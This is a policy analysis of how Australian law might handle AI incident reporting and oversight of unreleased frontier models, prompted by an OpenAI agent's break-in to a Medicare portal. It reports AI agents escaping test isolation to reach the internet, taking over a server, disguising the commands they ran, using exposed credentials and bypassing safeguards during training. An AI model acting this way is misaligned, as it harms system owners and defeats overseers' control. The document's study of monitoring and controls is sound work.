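The committee had delivered its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, by 24 November. Most of its 46 recommendations were about other subjects, such as copyright, data centres and work. According to Piper Alderman, it proposed a "proportionate, risk-based framework" for frontier AI, with penalties, that would require companies to monitor risks actively, meet clear deadlines for reporting incidents and accept independent evaluation and audits. The committee also wanted more money for the AI Safety Institute and a standing parliamentary committee on AI.

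Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* pointed out that none of this is law yet. The committee's report came two weeks after ministers had announced their own plan, and the committee acknowledged that the prime minister had already proposed a regulator. The report is therefore most useful on incident reporting where it adds details that ministers had left out, particularly the limited-use protection.

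The committee changed its position on that protection between October and November. In the letter, as Piper Alderman describes it, the protection covered information that a company disclosed voluntarily. In the final report, it covers information that companies are required to give. The change is significant because protection can encourage a company to volunteer information, but a company with a legal duty to disclose must do so anyway.

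### What should count as an incident

Whether California's law requires an incident to be reported depends largely on how much harm it did, and the Medicare breach did far too little. The rapid review, by contrast, called on the government to consider compulsory reporting of both "misaligned behaviour" and "agentic cyber incidents", meaning cases where an agent attacks or breaks into a computer.

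Misaligned behaviour alone would be too broad a trigger for reporting, because it includes harmless cheating on tests. If one run in 100,000 involved such behaviour, a billion runs would produce 10,000 reports, and the officials reading them could easily miss one about a government server.

A better trigger for reporting is unauthorised access by a developer's agent to somebody else's computer, whatever the damage. The Medicare breach would meet this test, based on the facts in OpenAI's own email. The number of reports should be manageable, since OpenAI's search through billions of runs has so far turned up four or five Australian agencies. The rule would miss agents that do harm without breaking in, like the one that submitted false visa applications, so Parliament would have to add a few other kinds of conduct to the definition and be able to extend it later.

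Letting each company decide which incidents are serious enough to report would be unwise. Members of the British parliament heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Even Services Australia, which had no commercial reason to play the breach down, rated it "low".

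### The 29 days under foreign deadlines

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The table shows how the foreign deadlines would have applied to those dates if each law had been in force and had required a report to Australia.

| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Last day to report | Days late on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act: 72 hours | Probably not, because its definition is close to California's | 15 August | 26 |
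| EU code of practice: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, if the breach was serious and the exclusion for research did not apply | 17 August | 24 |
| California's SB 53: 15 days | No, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small | 27 August | 14 |

OpenAI would have missed every deadline, but only the European one had a real chance of applying.

By September OpenAI also had its own targets for publishing incidents. The slower one allowed twelve business days for incidents that needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, that period would have ended on 28 August, a month before OpenAI published its apology. The company might answer that the Medicare breach needed more than a minor investigation, which shows how much discretion a voluntary target leaves it.

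Suppose Australia had required notice within 72 hours and OpenAI had given it on the last day, 15 August. If Services Australia had reacted as it did in September, it would have closed the portal on about 21 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. But 15 August was a Saturday, so a message to the same inbox might have waited even longer for an answer.

### When the deadline should start

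The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as the number of days. A deadline counted from the breach would have expired before OpenAI knew about it, while one counted from confirmation would let a company delay by continuing to investigate. Australia's privacy law, for instance, gives an organisation up to 30 days to assess whether a suspected data breach is serious enough to notify. If the same allowance had applied, OpenAI's 29 days would have been within the limit.

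It is more sensible to start the clock when someone at the company has reasonable grounds to suspect that an agent broke in. The first report would then contain errors, but the company could correct them. The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already requires reports in stages, with an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Staged reports would largely address Kwon's point about wanting more facts. Australia already requires owners of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours.

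If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when a company first suspects one, the company has a reason not to look very hard, so the rules also need to require monitoring. The committee recommended both a reporting duty and a monitoring duty.

### Whom to tell

Under the government's plan, companies would notify the Australian Government. That is too narrow, because two of the agencies in the 2026 cases belonged to states. The developer should tell the computer's owner directly, since only the owner can close the system.

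The national report should go to one place with staff on duty day and night. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is the obvious candidate because it already takes calls about cyber incidents at all hours. It could forward each report to the AI Safety Institute automatically, so the institute would not have to wait nine days for an agency to remember to notify it.

A single contact would also help developers. Kwon said OpenAI had learned to go through "all the right channels" so that different parts of government would know. A foreign company would struggle to work out on its own which of a dozen Australian bodies to tell, particularly in the first 48 hours.

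### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, and nobody outside the company was harmed. Airlines and hospitals collect reports of near misses because these are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

The rapid review recommended that the government explore protections for people who report incidents, near misses or vulnerabilities. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in AI safeguards. In its summary, the Society for Computers & Law includes near misses in that gap. The British AI Security Institute currently depends on voluntary cooperation, which the committee pointed out does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

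The best argument for including near misses in the reporting rules is that OpenAI's agents reached the internet during a hacking test 24 days before the Medicare breach. If a regulator had heard about this, it might have asked OpenAI whether its other agents could also get past their limits and whether anyone was watching them. It might just as easily have filed the report and done nothing, as OpenAI's own staff mostly did.

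Near misses don't need a 72-hour deadline, because no outsider has a system to repair. A developer could send a quarterly summary that counts each kind of failure and describes the worst. If an agent tried to break into an outside computer, the developer would still need to report it urgently, even if the attempt failed. The agents that tried to get around the controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare seem to have obtained only public material, but the institute would have wanted to know about the attempts.

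### Protection under the Cyber Security Act

Companies that suffer a cyberattack often hesitate to tell the government, because they may reveal that they broke security or privacy law. To reassure them, Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 limits how the government may use information about an incident that an affected organisation voluntarily gives to the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The government may use it to deal with the incident, but not to enforce most civil and regulatory laws against that organisation. Parliament passed a similar rule for information given to ASD.

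| What authorities might want to do | Does the protection allow it? |
|---|---|
| Help the victim, warn others and brief ministers | Yes |
| Use the information to seek a civil penalty from the organisation that gave it | Generally no |
| Use the information to investigate that organisation for a crime | Yes |
| Present the information in court as evidence against it | Generally no, even in most criminal cases |
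| Act on evidence obtained in another way | Yes |

Despite the protection, a company that reports an incident can still be prosecuted. Police can follow up what the company volunteered, but they need other evidence for a trial. A regulator can still use its own powers to demand the logs that the company described in its report.

The Act would have given OpenAI little protection in September. Parliament wrote the protection for organisations affected by an incident, typically the victims, and OpenAI's agent was the intruder. OpenAI also sent its email to Services Australia rather than to the Coordinator or ASD. Even if the Act had protected the report, the Australian Federal Police could still have investigated, so the Act was not the reason they didn't.

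The committee would extend the protection to the reports developers must make about possible unauthorised activity, but regulators could still punish a company on other evidence. The same Act already restricts how authorities may use another type of compulsory report. Since May 2025, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million have had to report within 72 hours any ransom they pay to hackers.

The precedent is imperfect because a business that pays a ransom is the victim of a crime, while a developer would be reporting what its own agent did to somebody else.

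### Fuller reporting or stronger enforcement

To illustrate what the protection might achieve, suppose a breach carries a fine of A$10 million and the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone will discover it. Without protection, reporting the breach costs the company A$10 million. Staying silent costs, on average, A$1 million plus a tenth of any penalty for concealment. That penalty would have to exceed A$90 million for reporting to be cheaper.

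If regulators cannot use the report but still prove the breach with other evidence in 30 per cent of cases, reporting costs the company A$3 million on average. A concealment penalty of just over A$20 million is then enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding. Companies also care about their reputations, and some employees would feel obliged to report a breach, so these figures exaggerate the temptation to hide one. But they show why protecting reports is attractive when outsiders rarely detect a breach on their own, as happened with the Medicare portal.

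By the same arithmetic, if audits and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, a concealment penalty above A$10 million would be enough without any protection. But former employees of AI companies told the British committee that contractual restrictions and financial pressures discourage people from raising concerns, according to Society for Computers & Law.

Protection would make enforcement harder, because a regulator would have to prove again, from other records, what the company had already admitted, and most of those records are on the developer's computers. The fairness argument for protection is also weak, because companies in Australia have no privilege against self-incrimination. Victims could lose evidence too. If Parliament copied the present restrictions on evidence, Services Australia might be unable to rely on OpenAI's report in a civil claim.

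The law should state plainly that regulators may follow leads from a company's incident report, even though they can't use the report itself as proof. Otherwise, if a report says that an agent entered a server on 19 June and the regulator then orders the company to hand over that day's transcript, a lawyer could argue that the investigation was not independent of the report. If a court agreed, a company could protect itself from almost any penalty by reporting early and in detail.

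American aviation offers a compromise. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. Under a similar system, developers who reported on time and truthfully would get generous protection for near misses and narrower protection for actual break-ins. OpenAI's email of 10 September would have been too late to qualify.

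## What a law must settle about unreleased models

Faster reporting would not have prevented the Medicare breach. A law meant to prevent such breaches would have to cover the developer's own training and testing, even when the work takes place abroad and the model is not for sale.

The Australian government does not yet have a bill, so it has not had to decide when the duties begin, whether they cover work overseas, who checks that work, or what an unreleased model may do on the live internet.

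### When the duties should begin

A law that applies only after a company releases its model would miss harm done before release. An agent with internet access can affect outsiders long before it has customers, and the Medicare model was never going to have any. Waiting for release would make the law easy to administer, because a regulator can see what companies sell, and would leave universities and small firms free to experiment. It is also sensible for most products, since a faulty product rarely harms the public before it leaves the factory.

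The EU AI Act mostly takes this approach, since a developer's duties depend on "placing on the market". The Act exempts research but not "testing in real world conditions", and a lawyer could argue that sending an agent to live government websites was such a test. The argument is weak because the Act's definition covers trials of a system for its intended purpose. Even if the argument succeeded, the model would still not have been on the market.

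The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, identified another weakness of checks before release in a proposed US framework. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the check would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time.

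Duties could instead begin with training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined such a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The British parliamentary committee also wants safeguards during development and a regulator that can pause high-risk training and testing, the Society for Computers & Law reported. In California, experts advising the governor recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

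The best argument for requiring an assessment before training is that developers now train models by letting them act. By the time training ends, an agent may have visited thousands of websites. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the Medicare model bypassed safeguards "during training". If that is right, a duty that began after training would have come too late. The drawback is that developers would have to predict behaviour the model hasn't learned yet. OpenAI could have written a careful assessment early in 2026 without foreseeing that a question about skin medicines would lead to a break-in.

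Research on unreleased models in 2025 concentrated on their internal use. METR, the testing organisation that later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model just before release is not enough. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed written policies on who may use an internal model and for what. Both focused more on theft, misuse by insiders and models that help to build their successors than on an agent looking up statistics. But their main point, that a company can run its most dangerous models where no outsider can see them, applies here.

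A law that takes "internal use" as its starting point might not cover a model still in training. OpenAI says the breach happened during "internal training and evaluation", and its lawyers could argue that the model was not yet in use.

That dispute would not arise if the duties began when a model first got live internet access. A developer knows when it connects a model, and the connection creates much of the danger to outsiders. Toby Walsh's suggestion that OpenAI could simply have disconnected the computer also supports this rule. But the rule alone would miss the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not meant to give those agents open internet access. The law would also need to cover tests that are safe only while the agents stay isolated.

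The law would probably work best if its duties began in stages. Basic duties to secure models and keep records could begin with training, and stricter conditions could apply before a developer connected a model to the internet or tested its hacking ability. Australia regulates gene technology in roughly this way. A committee at the research institution assesses low-risk laboratory work, riskier work needs a licence from the national regulator, and releasing an organism into the environment needs a separate licence. A laboratory has to comply even if it never plans to sell anything. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, similarly calls for official hazard levels based partly on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

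The Australian plan covers companies that "wish to operate in Australia", which includes OpenAI. But as with the committee's reporting duty, the bill would not cover the Medicare model if the duties applied to each model offered to Australians instead of to the company.

A threshold for "frontier" models could also exclude it. OpenAI has called the model experimental, which doesn't establish how capable it was. Jason Kwon described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated", so a weaker model might have managed it. A safer law would regulate companies above a certain size and cover every agent they run.

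### Tests run in another country

A country can make laws about conduct abroad that affects computers on its territory, and international law generally accepts this if the effects are substantial. But Australia can't send inspectors to San Francisco without permission, so the practical question is what it could make a foreign developer do.

#### Rules based on effects

Australia already applies its hacking offences to foreigners whose conduct has results in Australia. A new law could apply the same principle to developers, making a company responsible if its agent broke into an Australian computer, wherever the agent ran. The best argument for this is that it would cover every developer, including those with no Australian customers.

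Walayat Hussain, who runs an AI laboratory at the Australian Catholic University, favours requiring developers to notify the government when their models access its systems without permission. In September he told The Straits Times that the standards then being designed focused on data centres and copyright, and did not yet cover an overseas company's agent getting into a government system.

This approach works much less well for rules on how to run a test, because a developer may not know which countries an agent will reach. If 50 countries each set their own conditions for internet access, a developer might have to meet all of them to run one batch of research questions. The developer could block its agents from Australian government sites, which would protect the sites but also cut the agents off from statistics the government publishes for people to use.

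Australian courts are also cautious about orders with worldwide reach. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator ordered the social media company X to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X blocked them only in Australia. A Federal Court judge refused to extend an order to hide them worldwide, partly because it would have overridden other countries' right to decide what their residents could see. An order to stop an agent from attacking Australian servers would be easier to defend because it would protect computers in Australia, but that reason alone would less easily justify an order about how OpenAI trains all its models.

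#### Rules based on market access

The government's plan relies mainly on making companies accept certain conditions in return for access to Australian customers. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney supports this approach, and told The Straits Times that the Office of AI should tell the big companies to follow Australian rules if they want to operate in the country. She also said the companies should provide regular updates on their evaluations.

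Australia does something similar with medicines. A foreign factory has to meet Australian manufacturing standards before a company can sell its medicines there, and the Australian regulator often accepts an inspection by a trusted foreign agency. Few people would say this gives Australia control of the other country's drug industry, since the company can avoid the rules by selling elsewhere.

An AI developer could do the same, and Australia is a fairly small market. If the conditions became too expensive, a company might delay or withdraw its products there, which would also hurt its Australian customers.

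The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was more pessimistic about the UK's position. It noted that most leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach". British police and inspectors have no authority in those countries, but the committee overstated the limits on British law, because a company that wants British customers already has to follow British rules on many other subjects.

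#### Rules based on the place of development

The developer's home government has the most direct power because it can inspect the offices, seize records and stop a run. California's advisers want the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to make developers prepare for one. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum rules and leave states free to adopt stricter ones.

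Other countries could benefit from this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements its frontier AI law will affect AI governance around the world. But Australians have no vote there, and a state may care less about harm to a foreign government than to its own residents. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These can help outsiders judge a company's practices, but they are very different from conditions on what an agent may do to a website in another country.

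Australia could combine these approaches. It could use an effects-based law to cover break-ins and notice to victims, make proper controls on testing a condition of market access, and accept inspections by the developer's home country where they are good enough. A treaty would make all of this easier. The British committee is seeking evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when the UK holds the G20 presidency, but Australia can't wait for one because its bill is due the same year.

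### Evaluators inside the company

The Joint Select Committee's final report envisages independent evaluators embedded in AI developers, with "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman. They would be there while the company was still training a model, whereas outside testers typically get a nearly finished one for a limited time. They could presumably also read internal incident reports and ask an engineer why nobody had answered an alert.

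Amodei has proposed the same arrangement. The evaluators could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations, and he suggested bank supervision as a model, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* adds the example of the Pentagon, which stations staff in weapons factories to oversee work as it happens.

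The record of bank supervision is mixed. American examiners found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them. An evaluator who could only write reports might likewise find serious weaknesses in a model and fail to get them fixed.

A law must also settle who employs the evaluators. A licensed private body might find it easier to pay the salaries specialists command, but it would need other work from the industry and might hesitate to offend a developer. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run system could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

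#### The offshore route

Most frontier training takes place outside Australia. The committee suggested that companies training models overseas could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. Governments launched this network in November 2024, with Australia, Britain and the United States among its founding members.

OpenAI might host evaluators from the American or British institute. They would share their findings with the Australian institute, and the Australian regulator would treat those findings as evidence that OpenAI had complied. This resembles the arrangement for foreign medicine factories, and it is realistic for Australia because its own institute is so small.

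Foreign medicine inspectors have legal powers, but the British institute has none, so its staff might not see a model before release. American officials might refuse to share findings they considered secret. Australia could require OpenAI to consent to the exchange, but it could not order another government to take part.

Alastair MacGibbon, a former cyber security adviser to the prime minister, wants Australia to fund its institute properly and have it work with laboratories around the world. That would make Australia less dependent on the network and give it more to offer in return. The committee also recommended giving Australian agencies early access to frontier models that companies train in the country, though this would not have covered the Medicare model.

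#### The developers' own promises

In September, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic was working with evaluators who had inside access, according to InfoCom.

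These promises may produce useful evidence about what embedded evaluators need, but the companies can change the terms. Anthropic also plans to try voluntarily waiting 14 days before it uses a powerful new model to improve later ones. That is weaker than the law its chief executive, Amodei, proposes, which would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the AI race when he called for a slower one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei's own argument for legislation is at least as persuasive. He says that the public could be at risk if just one company broke its voluntary commitments, even if the others kept theirs.

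#### What evaluators could have seen in June

If evaluators had read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts out of a billion on 19 June, they would almost certainly have missed the Medicare run, because their chance of picking it would have been one in a million.

They would have had a better chance of following up the warning of 26 May, when agents reached the internet from a hacking test. If their questions had led OpenAI to search its recent runs, the company might have found the Medicare breach within days or weeks, and Services Australia could have closed the portal in July.

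This depends on somebody telling the evaluator about 26 May. "Employee-like access" is a vague standard, because most people at a large company know little about other teams' experiments. The law should instead guarantee access to the records the security team sees, including alerts and every report of an agent exceeding its limits. Evaluators would also need the right to take a concern to the regulator without the company's permission, since OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs and carried on.

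### Conditions for live internet access

The safest rule would be to keep unreleased models off the live internet. A developer can save copies of web pages and let agents practise on those, so a break-in affects only the developer's own servers. This works well for ordinary pages but poorly for a site like the Medicare portal, which produced tables on request. A saved copy would contain only the tables somebody had already requested. The agent would also get no practice with a live site, which was presumably part of the purpose.

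A more practical condition is that the agent use a gateway, a server that handles all its internet traffic. To load a page, the agent sends a request to the gateway, which checks it against a set of rules and either forwards or refuses it. An attempt to run commands on somebody else's server should fail there.

The gateway could also refuse to send any password or access key that the developer had not issued for the task. That rule would probably have stopped the agents that used exposed credentials at the two state agencies. Sunil Gupta, who runs the security company QNu Labs, told Business Standard that AI security remains exposed as long as agents can reach credentials that stay valid for a long time.

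Another useful rule would require the gateway to sign each request, so that a website's owner could see which company's agent was visiting. The gateway should do this because the agent might leave the signature out. With signed requests, Services Australia could have searched its logs for OpenAI's visits as soon as it read the email, and would have known whom to call about anything odd.

No gateway will catch every attack, because an attack can look like an ordinary search. Strict rules will also block some harmless requests. Agents may attack the gateway itself, as they attacked OpenAI's software server in July. A developer should therefore monitor its network separately and be able to cut the connection without relying on the gateway.

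Kwon told the Australian inquiry that organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, Information Age reported. They should, because criminals can use agents too. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls on governments to make developers, hosting services, deployers and users secure the systems they control. But a website's owner cannot decide whether a developer sends an experimental agent to it. The developer can also put controls on its agents much faster than governments can repair thousands of old websites.

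#### Who should approve the connection

Nobody can approve billions of runs one at a time, so an approval would have to cover a group of runs in which a particular model does a specified kind of task with specified tools and safeguards. A developer that changed the set-up, for example by switching off a filter, would need a new approval.

The team that runs the tests understands them best but also has the most to lose from a delay. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests within three days after agents took control of a server in July. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues proposed a separate oversight board inside the company. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the board's members would still work for the developer.

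A regulator would be more independent but could easily become a bottleneck. If five companies each changed one set-up a week, the regulator would receive 260 applications a year. When it fell behind, either research would stop or companies would go ahead without a proper check. It makes more sense for a company board to approve ordinary research agents, with an embedded evaluator who can object, and for the regulator to approve hacking tests with a live connection.

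The power to block a model is harder to design. Amodei wants governments to be able to stop the training or use of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Pankit Desai, who runs the cyber security company Sequretek, replied in Business Standard that nobody could enforce such a rule yet because the necessary measures of ability are still in development. He is right about those thresholds, but a rule about internet access avoids much of the problem, because a regulator can check whether a model has a connection without measuring its ability.

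#### What the logs should contain

Hussain wants companies to keep logs of what their agents access and to produce an audit trail on request. For each run, this would mean recording:

- the model, the task and the tools it could use;
- every request it sent and every reply it received, with the times;
- which safeguards were on, and who had approved the set-up;
- any alerts, and what staff did about them.

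The developer should store these logs where the agent can't change them, since some of OpenAI's agents disguised commands they had run. It should also keep them for longer than the six-month minimum the EU AI Act sets for certain high-risk systems, because in October 2026 OpenAI was still checking tests from the previous November. Two years would leave a comfortable margin.

Storing records is much cheaper than searching them. At a typical cloud price of about US$1 per terabyte a month for archived data, the 50 petabytes that OpenAI was reviewing would cost about US$50,000 a month to keep, though reading the data back would cost extra. OpenAI was spending about US$500,000 a day on its search. It had kept the records of the Medicare run, but another developer might delete such records after a month.

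### The options applied to the Medicare breach

The table assumes that each rule had been in force on 19 June and that OpenAI had followed it, except for rules that only punish a break-in. Controls on the agent's connection would have had the best chance of preventing the breach.

| Option | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | None | OpenAI did not plan to release the model |
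| Risk assessment before training or internal use | Probably none | OpenAI would have had to foresee a break-in during a research task |
| Practice on saved web pages | Prevented | The agent could not have reached the portal, though it might not have found the statistic either |
| Gateway for internet access | Probably prevented | It would have had to recognise the commands sent to the server |
| Live monitoring with an alarm | Detected, perhaps in time to stop it | Somebody, or an automatic cut-off, would have had to respond quickly |
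| Approval by a board or regulator | Prevented only if it led to better controls | Approval alone would not have changed what the agent could do |
| Embedded evaluators | Perhaps detected sooner | They could have followed up the warning of 26 May |
| Secure, long-lasting logs | Easier to investigate and punish | OpenAI already had the main records, so outsiders would have gained most |
| Emergency shutdown power | None | The agent had finished before anyone knew about the breach |
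| A wait before models help to build later ones | None | The agent was looking up a statistic |
| Effects-based ban on break-ins | Only punished | It would have applied after the breach, though the threat might have encouraged better controls |
| Conditions on market access | Depended on the conditions | Australia could have used them to require a gateway, monitoring or evaluators |
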